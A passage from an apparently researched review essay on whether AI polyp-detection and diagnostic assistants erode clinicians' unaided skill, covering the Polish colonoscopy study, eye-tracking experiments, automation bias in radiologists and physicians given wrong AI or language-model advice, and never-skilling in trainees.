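
If the fall in unaided detection in Poland was real and AI caused it, the doctors might have become less able to search a bowel, or they might have kept their skill but searched less carefully. The number of adenomas they found cannot distinguish between these explanations, but evidence about how fast detection falls, whether it recovers and how the doctors do on a test could.

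### Three ways detection could fall

Skill should decay slowly in people with decades of experience, and the decay should depend on how much unaided work they still do. Switching the AI off would not restore the skill until they had practised again, and trying hard on a test would not help much.

A changed habit of looking is a different problem from lost skill. A doctor who works with CADe may look mostly near the middle of the picture because the software covers the edges, and may unintentionally keep doing so when the software is off. Such a habit could form over weeks of aided work and fade over weeks of unaided work.

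If doctors make less effort because they expect help, their effort should drop as soon as they expect it and recover as soon as they know there is none. The 747 pilots behaved somewhat like this, since their minds wandered much less when they flew the aircraft themselves.

| | Onset | Once the aid is gone | On a test the person knows is unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Slow, over months or years | Stays low until the person practises | Poor |
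| Changed habit of looking | Days or weeks | Recovers gradually | Somewhat poor, but better once someone points out the habit |
| Reduced effort | Immediate | Recovers at once | Normal |

These predictions are rough, and nobody has measured how long a habit formed with CADe would last. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that automation bias and complacency disappear when the automation does, so they are separate from any effect on a person's skill. But a habit might outlast the automation by a few weeks, so poor work on a day without AI does not prove that skill has been lost.

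### How much practice the Polish doctors lost

The Polish records allow a rough check on skill decay. Budzyń and colleagues analysed 795 unaided examinations from before AI and 648 from after it. On those figures, unaided work fell by

(795 − 648) ÷ 795 = 18 per cent

while the adenoma detection rate fell by 21 per cent. The two percentages are close, but this is almost certainly a coincidence. If detection rose and fell in proportion to recent practice, a doctor who halved their workload would soon have half the detection rate, which is hard to believe of such experienced people. After AI arrived, the doctors still did 47 per cent of the analysed examinations without it, or about 34 each.

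Research on forgetting also suggests that the drop was too fast to be lost skill. The rate that the 2025 meta-analysis estimated for accuracy in movement skills implies that after two months without practice, people lose about 15 per cent of what they gained from training. The doctors had had AI for roughly that long by the average examination in the later period. The comparison is loose because a detection rate does not measure what someone gained from training, but the Polish doctors seem to have declined at least as fast as people who had stopped practising altogether.

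The analysed examinations don't represent all the doctors' work, so this argument rests on a false assumption. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, all screening examinations, and patients with known growths, bowel surgery or inflammatory bowel disease. Leaving out screening matters most, because any screening examinations the doctors did before AI arrived were also unaided, and the screening programme stopped soon after AI arrived.

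Suppose that diagnostic patients simply took the places of screening patients, so that the doctors were as busy as before. They would then have done about 1,382 examinations in the earlier period, all unaided, and their unaided work would have fallen by

1 − (648 ÷ 1,382) = 53 per cent

If they also did the 400 omitted examinations entirely with AI, and had been correspondingly busier beforehand, the fall would be 64 per cent.

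Even so, a doctor who does about three unaided examinations a week is still using the skill. Aided examinations also provide some practice, since the doctor still steers the camera and looks at the picture. Four of the 19 doctors did fewer than ten colonoscopies in one of the two periods, so the averages don't describe everyone. But disuse is a poor explanation for the group losing a fifth of its detection rate in three months, whether the doctors gave up a fifth of their unaided work or more than half.

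### Habit or effort

Budzyń and colleagues assume that people naturally come to over-rely on a system's recommendations, and so become less motivated, focused and responsible when making decisions without it. They do not attribute the decline to disuse.

The Polish data don't fit the simple explanation that doctors try less hard when AI is helping, because the doctors presumably knew when it wasn't. CADe marks enough harmless tissue that a doctor would soon notice if the marks were missing. The lowered effort would have to carry over from days with AI to days without it, and that would be hard to distinguish from a habit.

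A habit would explain the decline better. It could form within weeks and persist on days without AI, as long as using AI on other days reinforced it. A habit would also fit the results of Pedersen and colleagues, who tested doctors after CADe was no longer available, but not the steady Japanese charts. This explanation is therefore a guess that fits two of the three studies.

The Polish team could use its existing data to test for a habit of lowered attention. Because the schedule was random, some unaided days came straight after a day with AI and others came after another unaided day. If the habit wears off quickly, detection should be worse on the days straight after AI, whereas lost skill should affect both kinds of day equally. If the 648 examinations were split evenly between the two, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so the comparison could reveal only a large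 effect.

### What eye tracking shows

The main evidence that CADe changes how people look at a colonoscopy comes from a German experiment, reported in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-one people, 11 of them experienced, watched 29 short videos twice, three weeks apart, once with marks from a 2020 version of a commercial CADe system and once without. Seventeen videos contained a single polyp, and the other 12 contained only false marks.

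| Median result | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Eye travel, all videos | 248.9 cm | 232.7 cm |
| Eye travel, videos with only false marks | 369.0 cm | 329.8 cm |
| Time to report a polyp | 2.97 seconds | 2.90 seconds |
| Times a person mistook normal tissue for a polyp | 4 | 6 |

Participants' eyes travelled 6.5 per cent less with CADe overall, and 11 per cent less in the videos without a polyp, where they had to keep searching. Troya and colleagues think the participants were probably waiting for a box to appear.

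The participants found as many polyps with CADe as without it, but the videos were too easy for much of a difference to show. Both novices and experienced staff typically found 16 of the 17 polyps. They were also watching recordings instead of steering a camera. Most importantly for the question raised by the Polish study, the experiment compared looking with the marks on and off, and did not test whether months of working with CADe change how someone looks without it.

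Shorter eye travel may not be a bad sign. Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025), in *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, tracked the eyes of five expert endoscopists during 158 real colonoscopies. The doctors' eyes moved less in examinations where they found an adenoma than in those where they found none (29.9 versus 33.3 pixels every 30 milliseconds), and spent more time on the bottom edge of the screen (13.7 versus 9.6 per cent). The researchers excluded time spent examining and removing polyps, so the slower movement did not come only from doctors looking at polyps they had already found.

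This is weak evidence that doctors whose eyes move slowly find more polyps, because the study included only five doctors and the odds ratio of 4.57 for small eye movements had an interval from 1.03 to 20.27. Still, the result undermines the assumption that shorter eye travel means less effort. Where people look may matter more than how far their eyes travel. Troya and colleagues cite earlier work linking polyp detection to time spent looking at a U-shaped area along the bottom of the screen, and they worry that trainees who rely on CADe will not develop this gaze pattern.

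A 2020 experiment on breast screening tested more directly whether people search less when they expect help. Fifty-two non-experts looked for clusters of tiny calcium deposits in artificial images. In one condition they searched alone, and in the other they searched alone and then again with computer prompts. People expecting prompts covered less of the image before the prompts appeared. The researchers called this a possible "safety-net" effect. The result supports the idea that effort can drop as soon as someone expects help.

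However, the participants were not significantly worse at finding the clusters that the computer failed to mark. Budzyń and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that physicians detected significantly less when they expected AI support, but the participants were not physicians, and searching less widely does not necessarily mean missing cancers. The experiment is also weak evidence about the Polish doctors' work on days without AI, when no second search with AI would follow.

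Newer eye-tracking studies of mammogram readers have had mixed results. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced results in which AI improved radiologists' detection of breast cancer and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. Radiologists who look at less of the image could therefore be responding efficiently to good advice.

Lowered attention becomes dangerous when the AI's advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2026 study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI, and their gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked fewer times and for less time at cases where the AI had missed a cancer. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) on those cases fell from 71 per cent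 without AI to 39 per cent with it. A related conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports a much smaller change for false alarms, with each fixation lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56.

These readers were working with AI, so the results show automation bias rather than a lasting change in how they search. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* is registered as a completed study of endoscopists' gaze during colonoscopy in 52 patients. Its results could show whether CADe changes gaze when the doctor is also steering the camera.

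### Whether people notice their own decline

If doctors could tell that they were getting worse, they might correct the problem themselves. Macnamara and colleagues give a reason to think they cannot, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People who stop doing a task know that they have stopped, so they may suspect that they are rusty.
2. People who work with an AI assistant go on doing the task, and their results stay good.
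3. They take the good results as a sign of their own skill, especially as the AI makes the work feel easier.

Conclusion: their skill may fade without their noticing.

A surgeon who uses an AI assistant might feel as capable as ever because the operations keep succeeding, and never consider how they would manage difficult anatomy without it.

Macnamara and colleagues present most of this as hypothesis. They call their paper a "theoretical perspective" and wrote in 2024 that they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skill. Their evidence that unused skills fade comes mainly from studies of forgetting and of automation, including the 747 study, which did not measure the pilots' earlier skill. They infer that AI will do more damage than older automation because it takes over more of the thinking, and because cognitive skills fade faster. That inference holds only if people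 stop thinking when the AI is on. They support the claim that experts fail to notice their skills fading with reasoning and examples, but no measurements.

However, most of the airline pilots Ebbatson studied thought automation had weakened their flying. A pilot may believe that automation generally weakens flying skills and still misjudge how much skill they have lost themselves.

An endoscopist might also not notice the decline because the numbers are small. Among 34 unaided patients, a Polish doctor would expect to find an adenoma in about ten at the old detection rate and about eight at the new one. Chance alone typically moves the count by two or three in either direction, so even a doctor who kept careful count and had no false confidence from working with AI would be unlikely to spot the change. A missed polyp also usually isn't discovered that day. Macnamara and colleagues could therefore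 be right that experts will not notice the decline, even if their explanation is wrong.

### Why the cause matters

A hospital can address lowered attention without retraining anyone. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers mention nudges and "cognitive forcing", which means making people think for themselves, for example by having them commit to an answer before seeing the computer's. Committing first suits a radiologist reading a still image better than an endoscopist with a live camera, who would have to search each stretch of bowel before switching on the computer's marks.

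Habits of looking also seem to respond quickly to prompting. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, from the American Gastroenterological Association, reports a randomised trial in which 18 endoscopists did some examinations with an eye tracker guiding their gaze towards the edges of the screen. They found adenomas in 53.3 per cent of patients with the guidance and 39.2 per cent without it, in about the same looking time (8.4 and 8 minutes). The doctors knew when they had the guidance and may have tried harder, and they did not find noticeably more advanced adenomas. The trial suggests that experienced endoscopists can redirect their gaze without months of retraining, but it does not show that guidance would undo a habit formed with CADe.

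None of this would help a doctor who could no longer recognise a flat polyp, because that doctor could look in the right places and still miss it. They would need to practise on examples with feedback.

Lost skill and lowered attention need different remedies. Retraining doctors who had only relaxed would take up clinic time, and they might relax again after passing the final test. Doctors who had lost skill would try harder if the hospital merely reminded them to pay attention, but they would go on missing polyps while the hospital believed it had dealt with the problem. The choice of test could also lead a hospital to confuse the two. An announced test may miss lowered effort because people try harder when tested, while routine records could show the decline but not its cause.

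Lowered attention may also become lost skill if it goes uncorrected, because a doctor who waits for the AI to mark an image is no longer practising the search. After five years the doctor may need retraining, when a reminder would have been enough at the start.

### A study that could separate them

To distinguish the three explanations, a randomised crossover trial would need experienced endoscopists who had never used CADe, and it might run like this:

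1. Everyone works unaided for three months, which gives each doctor a baseline.
2. The researchers randomly divide the doctors into two groups. For six months, one group has CADe on a randomly chosen half of its days, and the other has none.
3. The groups swap for another six months. The doctors who have given up CADe get no retraining.
4. Four months into each group's time with CADe, a randomly chosen half of its doctors get a short reminder to search systematically, along with live feedback on their gaze.

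A crossover trial of CADe would need to measure any effect that lasts after the swap, although in an ordinary crossover trial such an effect is a problem because it contaminates the second period. The cleanest comparison would be between the two groups before the swap, when one had never used CADe. After the swap, the doctors who gave it up would show how fast any loss recovered. The Norwegian trial could not make the first comparison, and it had no planned unaided days while the doctors were using CADe, so it could have missed a temporary drop in unaided performance.

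The researchers would record detection, withdrawal time and gaze on the unaided days. A drop on the first unaided days after CADe arrived would suggest reduced effort carried over from the aided days. A decline over several weeks, with doctors looking less at the edges of the screen, would suggest a habit, particularly if the reminder reversed it. A slower decline that the reminder did not affect would suggest lost skill.

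Every three months, the doctors would also take an announced test on video clips, knowing that they had no AI and were being scored. The clips would have to be much harder than those in the German experiment, and each test would need new ones of equal difficulty. If detection had fallen in the clinic but not on the test, the doctors would still have the skill of recognising polyps. They would also need a simulator test, because watching clips does not test whether they can still steer the camera to expose hidden stretches of bowel.

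The researchers could add two things to the study with little extra effort. When showing some of the clips, they could tell the doctors that they would see those clips again with CADe marks, which would repeat the 2020 breast-screening experiment with experts. They could also ask the doctors to predict their scores before each test. If the scores fell while the predictions stayed the same, this would be the first direct evidence for Macnamara and colleagues' suggestion that people may not notice their skills declining.

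The video test would need far fewer people than the clinic comparison, because every scored clip contains a polyp and most patients do not have one that a doctor will find. Suppose 20 doctors each watched 100 clips per test and began by finding 80 per cent of the polyps. The smallest change the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 2,000) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. Doctors would differ in how much they changed, so the real figure would be somewhat larger. Detecting a six-point fall in the clinic takes more than 800 unaided examinations in each group.

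## Whether unaided skill is what catches an AI's errors

Most studies of pilots and endoscopists tested people with the automation off, so they provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would catch the machine's errors while it is running. Casner and colleagues came closest to testing this when they made instruments fail in the 747 simulator with the alerts secretly disabled. Omer Ahmad's worry that doctors who lose their skills could not spot an AI's errors therefore still rests mostly on reasoning. Some evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave radiologists and other physicians wrong advice and recorded who followed it.

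### Why a supervisor needs independent evidence

To catch a machine's error, a person needs a reason, independent of the machine, to think it is wrong. An endoscopist who can't recognise a flat polyp unaided has no reason to doubt the AI when it fails to mark one. Similarly, a pilot who has lost track of the route has no reason to object when the flight management computer turns the aircraft the wrong way.

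An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI misses 10 per cent of lesions, and a clinician working alone finds 75 per cent of all lesions and the same share of those the AI misses. The clinician then gets out of practice and finds only 60 per cent, a fall of a fifth, which is about the same proportion as in the Polish study. Assume also that the clinician accepts every correct mark the AI makes.

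| Out of 1,000 lesions (invented figures) | Clinician in practice | Clinician out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI misses | 100 | 100 |
| Clinician finds, among those 100 | 75 | 60 |
| Both miss | 25 (2.5%) | 40 (4%) |
| Total found with the AI on | 975 (97.5%) | 960 (96%) |
| Total found with the AI off | 750 (75%) | 600 (60%) |

The share of lesions that both miss is

m × (1 − s)

where m is the share the AI misses and s is the share of those that the clinician finds. The number of missed lesions rises by 60 per cent whether the AI is on or off. But with the AI on, detection slips by only 1.5 percentage points, which a hospital could easily overlook. By the usual sample-size formula, a hospital would need about 150 lesions in each period to detect the fall in unaided work and about 2,200 to detect the fall in aided work. It would also have to know about the lesions that everybody missed,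 and it usually doesn't.

The same figures give some support to people who are less worried about deskilling. An out-of-practice clinician with the AI misses 40 lesions, while a practised clinician alone misses 250. Deskilling leaves patients worse off only when the AI is down, or compared with having a practised clinician who also uses the AI.

### When people and software miss the same lesions

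The lesions the AI misses will often be harder than others for the clinician to find, although the example assumes they are not. A person may also miss a growth that is too faint for the software to detect, and CADe cannot mark a polyp behind a fold if the endoscopist never brings it into the camera's view. The next table keeps the AI's 10 per cent miss rate and the one-fifth fall in skill, but varies how many of the AI's misses the clinician would find.

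| Share of the AI's misses that the clinician finds, before and after the fall in skill | Both miss, before | Both miss, after |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, then 76% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 75%, then 60% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 40%, then 32% | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The more often the clinician and the software miss the same lesions, the more lesions go unfound and the less difference the clinician's skill makes. Skill helps most with errors that a person would easily spot, such as an obvious polyp that the software misses because someone changed the lighting. A clinician's overall unaided detection rate isn't enough to determine which row of the table applies.

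*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports the cancers missed when an AI read mammograms first and a person read them second. The second readers missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. The AI had marked the other 13, but the readers dismissed the marks. Those 13 were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. People therefore also need skill to recognise when the AI is right. The 45 cancers exclude any that the AI missed and the second readers caught, so this count doesn't measure how often human skill made up for the AI's misses.

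### Skill that people have but don't use

The invented clinician also searches equally hard with the AI on and off, but real readers may not. In *Automation bias in action*, the ten British breast-screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, caught 71 per cent of the AI's missed cancers when reading alone but only 39 per cent with the AI on.

It helps to split the chance of catching an AI's miss into two parts:

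c = s × u

Here s is again the person's unaided skill at finding the lesions the AI misses, and u is the fraction of that skill they still use with the AI on. Treating the two medians as if they were averages, the British readers had a u of about 39 ÷ 71, or 0.55. In the invented example, u was 1. With a u of 0.55, the practised clinician and the AI would together miss

0.10 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.55) = 5.9 per cent

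of lesions instead of 2.5 per cent. After the fall in skill they would miss 6.7 per cent. Deference to the AI would cost 3.4 percentage points, and the loss of skill would add only another 0.8.

That value of u is uncertain because the test set contained far more AI errors than readers would see in a clinic. The AI had missed cancers in 14 of the 60 examinations and raised false alarms in another 14. Readers who see errors less often might trust the software more, which would make u even lower.

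The readers also seem to have become less willing to recall patients for further tests. Where the AI raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39 per cent of the examinations, up from 21 per cent without AI. If they had simply deferred to the AI's marks, that figure should have fallen. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which the AI made three marks, all with low suspicion scores. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them about harmless tissue, just as the absence of a mark reassured them about cancers. All the readers did the unaided round first, so some of the change could come from repeating the test.

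*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar trade-off in a larger experiment. Radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and settled the results by discussion. With AI, the share of cancers they caught fell from 81 to 75 per cent, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67 to 86 per cent. They caught 16 cancers with AI that they had missed without it, and missed 39 that they had caught without it. Some results would differ between any two readings, but the net loss of 23 cancers was statistically significant. The radiologists had found those 39 cancers without AI, so a lack of skill is a poor explanation for missing them with it.

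### Wrong advice and years of experience

If skill protects people from bad advice, experienced clinicians should follow bad advice less often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category each time. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

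*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nine radiologists using real software that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The researchers recorded how often the radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm at those spots.

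| Readers | Mammograms: right category with correct advice | Mammograms: right category with wrong advice | Brain scans: certain there was no aneurysm, without AI | Brain scans: certain there was no aneurysm, with a false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

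Experience clearly helped in both experiments, but in the mammogram experiment even the most experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Inside Precision Medicine reports that this group averaged more than 15 years of experience.

Correct advice also hid the differences between the groups. The least and most experienced radiologists were only 2.6 percentage points apart in accuracy when the AI's advice was correct, but 25.7 points apart when it was incorrect. A hospital that looked only at results from cases where the AI was right would have little idea which radiologists could cope when it was wrong.

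The mammogram figures don't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because every reading came with a suggestion and nobody knows how many of those mammograms the radiologists would have got right alone. The 30 per cent error rate in the main set was also artificially high, and no patient's care depended on the answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that partly fills this gap. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy below the level people reached with no advice. The review also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

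Kim and colleagues did include readings without AI, and these complicate the idea that unaided skill protects people from an AI's errors. Without AI, the inexperienced and very experienced readers did equally well at the 30 spots, with each group certain that there was no aneurysm at 19 of them. With the AI's false marks, the inexperienced readers were certain at only 7, while the very experienced readers stayed at 19.

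One explanation is that the inexperienced readers passed over the harmless loops without noticing them, while the experts saw them and knew why they were harmless. Both groups would answer correctly on their own, but only the experts would have a reason to reject the software's answer when it differed from theirs. If so, a test of whether people catch an AI's errors would need to ask for their reasons as well as their answers. Each group had only three readers, so the experiment was too small to test this explanation adequately.

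False alarms are also easier to catch than misses. To catch a false alarm, the reader has to judge only the spot the software marked. To catch a miss, the reader has to search everything it left unmarked, and working with AI may take away practice at that search. Many of the readers in the aneurysm study assumed that the software was good at finding aneurysms and worried little about what it might miss. The experts in that study who resisted false marks might not have handled missing marks as well. The British breast-screening readers were also experienced, and they handled missing marks less well than those experts handled false ones.

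Legal worries can also stop people from acting on their skill. Kim and colleagues report that two radiologists would feel obliged to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of possible legal consequences. More practice at reading scans would not remove that pressure.

### Advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for its diagnosis, which gives experts more to check and may also make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study, led by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital, in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). At that ratio, if less expert readers accepted half of the wrong suggestions, more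 expert readers would accept about 35 per cent.

Better-written reasons, by contrast, raised the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, four of the five readers accepted the model's persuasive but wrong account of why a mass in the chest wall was a synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer. The study is some of the best evidence that expertise protects people from bad advice, but expertise was not randomly assigned, so the experts may have differed in other ways, such as being more willing to disagree.

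Two randomised trials tested physicians who had taken courses on using AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran one of them in Pakistan in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each physician was given six written cases. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

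| | Error-free advice | Advice wrong in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The second column mixes cases with good and bad advice. If the physicians did as well as the other group when the advice was good, their accuracy when it was bad was about

2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 62 per cent

for the first-choice diagnosis. So the wrong advice probably changed many answers, but most answers survived it. The trial had no group without advice, and all the participants had taken the course, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also did not compare experienced physicians with inexperienced ones.

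In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without advice or with GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience.

| Format of the advice | Change in accuracy compared with no advice | Gave the same answer as the model when it was wrong |
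|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +5.0 points, not significant | 25 to 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points, not significant | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Where a range appears, the result depended on whether the model's explanation was also wrong. The researchers assigned the formats at random, so the groups should have had similar skill, yet they made the same errors as the model at very different rates. How a model's advice is presented can apparently matter as much as who receives it.

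That conclusion needs some caution. The model was wrong on different cases in different formats. It missed about five of the 20 when it gave a diagnosis alone, seven with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues also counted any matching answer as following the advice, even if the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone. Counting these shared misses makes experts look more deferential than they are.

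Another trial improved how well physicians dealt with errors without changing their skill. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases, three of them with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, along with a score and a traffic light showing how reliable its advice was on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light was based on ratings from three other language models, so the physicians were partly relying on those models to check ChatGPT, which can work well only if they don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

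Skilled people can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but one suggestion is that they dismissed correct answers that conflicted with their first impressions. The review also reports an experiment in which wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. Deferring to a machine may therefore be part of a general tendency to defer to anyone who seems knowledgeable.

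### How far expertise is necessary

The two parts of c = s × u explain most of these results. Looking carefully doesn't help a person whose s is zero, and skill makes no difference if u is zero. Mitchell and colleagues accept both points. They say that a person needs solid knowledge of a field to step in when automation fails, and that experts rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own specialty.

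Catching an AI's error requires independent evidence, and the supervisor's own skill is only one source of it. A second reader may catch a cancer on a mammogram that the first reader and the AI missed. In colonoscopy, a laboratory can determine whether a growth the endoscopist removed was an adenoma, so a false alarm can be corrected. But if the software fails to mark a polyp and the endoscopist doesn't see it, nobody removes it and the laboratory has nothing to examine. The endoscopist's own ability to find polyps is almost indispensable for catching that kind of error.

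How much unaided skill helps a doctor check an AI's work also depends on the task. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests that a doctor can easily check a mark on an image by looking at the marked area, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. On that view, a doctor with weak search skills could still reject many of CADe's false marks, but a doctor who could no longer reason through a difficult case would struggle to judge a language model's answer. The review calls this a hypothesis, and no experiment has tested it directly.

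There is stronger evidence that expertise is not enough to catch an AI's errors than that losing it would do harm. In several experiments, experienced people followed wrong advice or missed things they could find alone. The evidence for harm comes mostly from comparing experts with beginners, and a beginner is a poor stand-in for an expert who has lost practice. Such an expert may stay confident enough to overrule the AI when it is right, or may keep enough general knowledge to resist an implausible suggestion even after becoming worse at finding small lesions, and nobody knows which is more common.

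### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have followed the same people's unaided skill over time while also measuring how many of an AI's errors they catch. The search behind *Augmentation or erosion*, which its author updated in August 2026, found only one study with direct evidence about unaided skill after exposure to AI, the Polish one. That study did not record which polyps the software failed to mark, so it cannot show how many of those the doctors caught. Gan and Gan, who model how organisations maintain the ability to check a machine's work, also find that no existing evidence isolates the effect of a change in practice on later independent detection.

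The British breast-screening study came closest, because it measured the same readers alone and with the AI. But the two rounds were only six weeks apart, and the researchers were not studying a change in skill. They could still check whether the readers who caught the most cancers alone also caught the most cancers that the AI missed, but with only ten readers, the answer would be very uncertain.

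A long-term trial of CADe that regularly tested its doctors on unaided video clips could also measure how well they catch the AI's errors, by adding clips with AI marks and deliberately removing the marks from a few real polyps. No patient would be at risk. The removals would have to be rare, or the doctors would soon stop trusting the software. If a doctor's unaided score and the number of unmarked polyps they caught both fell over a year, that would support Ahmad's view that doctors need unaided skill to spot the errors. If the doctor caught fewer unmarked polyps but their unaided score held steady, the problem would be deference to the AI, which more practice without it might not fix.

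## Whether people trained with automation acquire the skill at all

The pilots and endoscopists in the studies so far all had the skill already, and even the students in the flight-planning experiment had learned to calculate by hand before they used the automated version. A doctor who learns colonoscopy in a hospital where CADe is always on may have no experience of working without it.

Neither the reassuring nor the worrying results from experienced people carry over to trainees. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots who learned hand flying well can keep the skill with occasional practice, but that conclusion doesn't cover pilots who never learned it well. The experienced Norwegian doctors found as much after giving up CADe as before, but they were returning to a way of searching that they already knew. The Polish doctors may have slipped into a habit of waiting for the software's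 marks, but a trainee with no old habits might respond to the same software differently, for better or worse.

### Never-skilling and mis-skilling

Medical educators warn of never-skilling, where a trainee never acquires the skill, and mis-skilling, where a trainee learns the AI's errors as if they were correct. A trainee whose software regularly misses a certain kind of flat growth might come to see that growth as normal tissue and keep missing it when the software is off.

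Both terms entered the medical literature in 2025, alongside deskilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol with introducing the three together. Berzin and Topol defined all three that October in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025), published in *The Lancet*. But a *New England Journal of Medicine* review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), had appeared two months earlier, and Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* attributes all three ideas to it. Either group may have taken the terms from someone else.

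Never-skilling is mainly a danger for beginners, while mis-skilling can happen to anyone who accepts wrong output without checking it. But *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a doctor with long general experience may know very little about a particular disease and so be a beginner in that area.

A news article from JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, describes three ways that Liu and colleagues propose never-skilling could happen. Students may get their answers from the AI and so never learn to reason through a case. They may fail to learn when to trust its output and when to check it. They may also stop noticing when they are unsure. A student affected in the second or third way might know plenty of medicine and still oversee the AI poorly.

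The evidence for mis-skilling is thin. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite a study in which misleading AI explanations lowered medical students' diagnostic accuracy below that of students given no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. Tsim and colleagues treat this as mis-skilling, but it could equally be automation bias, since a student may follow a bad explanation once and forget it by the next day. To demonstrate mis-skilling, researchers would have to remove the AI and show that students later repeated its errors in their own work.

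### Trainees who find more with AI on

The main trial of CADe with trainees, ENDOAID-TRAIN, took place at a Hong Kong hospital in 2021 and 2022 (Lau, Ho and colleagues, 2023, *Effect of real-time computer-aided polyp detection system (ENDO-AID) on adenoma detection*). Its 22 trainees had each done fewer than 500 colonoscopies. The researchers randomly assigned patients to an examination with or without CADe and counted the patients in whom the trainee found an adenoma.

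| Trainee's experience | With CADe | Without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 colonoscopies | 66 of 110 (60.0%) | 44 of 105 (41.9%) |
| 200 to 500 colonoscopies | 156 of 276 (56.5%) | 125 of 275 (45.5%) |
| All trainees | 222 of 386 (57.5%) | 169 of 380 (44.5%) |

The 13-point gain is good news for the trainees' patients. The same trainees did examinations with and without the software, so the gain shows how much the software helped while they were using it, not whether they learned anything.

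If anything, the table shows how AI can hide a lack of skill. With CADe on, the beginners did at least as well as the more experienced trainees, so a supervisor who saw only those results could not tell which group was less skilled. The beginners' larger gain from CADe could easily be chance. Lau and colleagues call it significantly larger, but their p-values compare each group with its own controls, and a direct comparison of the two gains gives a p-value of about .4.

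The software also did little to improve the trainees' judgement about what to remove. They removed at least one growth that was neither an adenoma nor a related precancerous growth in 52.1 per cent of patients examined with CADe, compared with 35.0 per cent of those examined without it. Detection of advanced adenomas was no higher with CADe (8.3 versus 10.0 per cent), but the trial was too small to settle whether CADe affects it.

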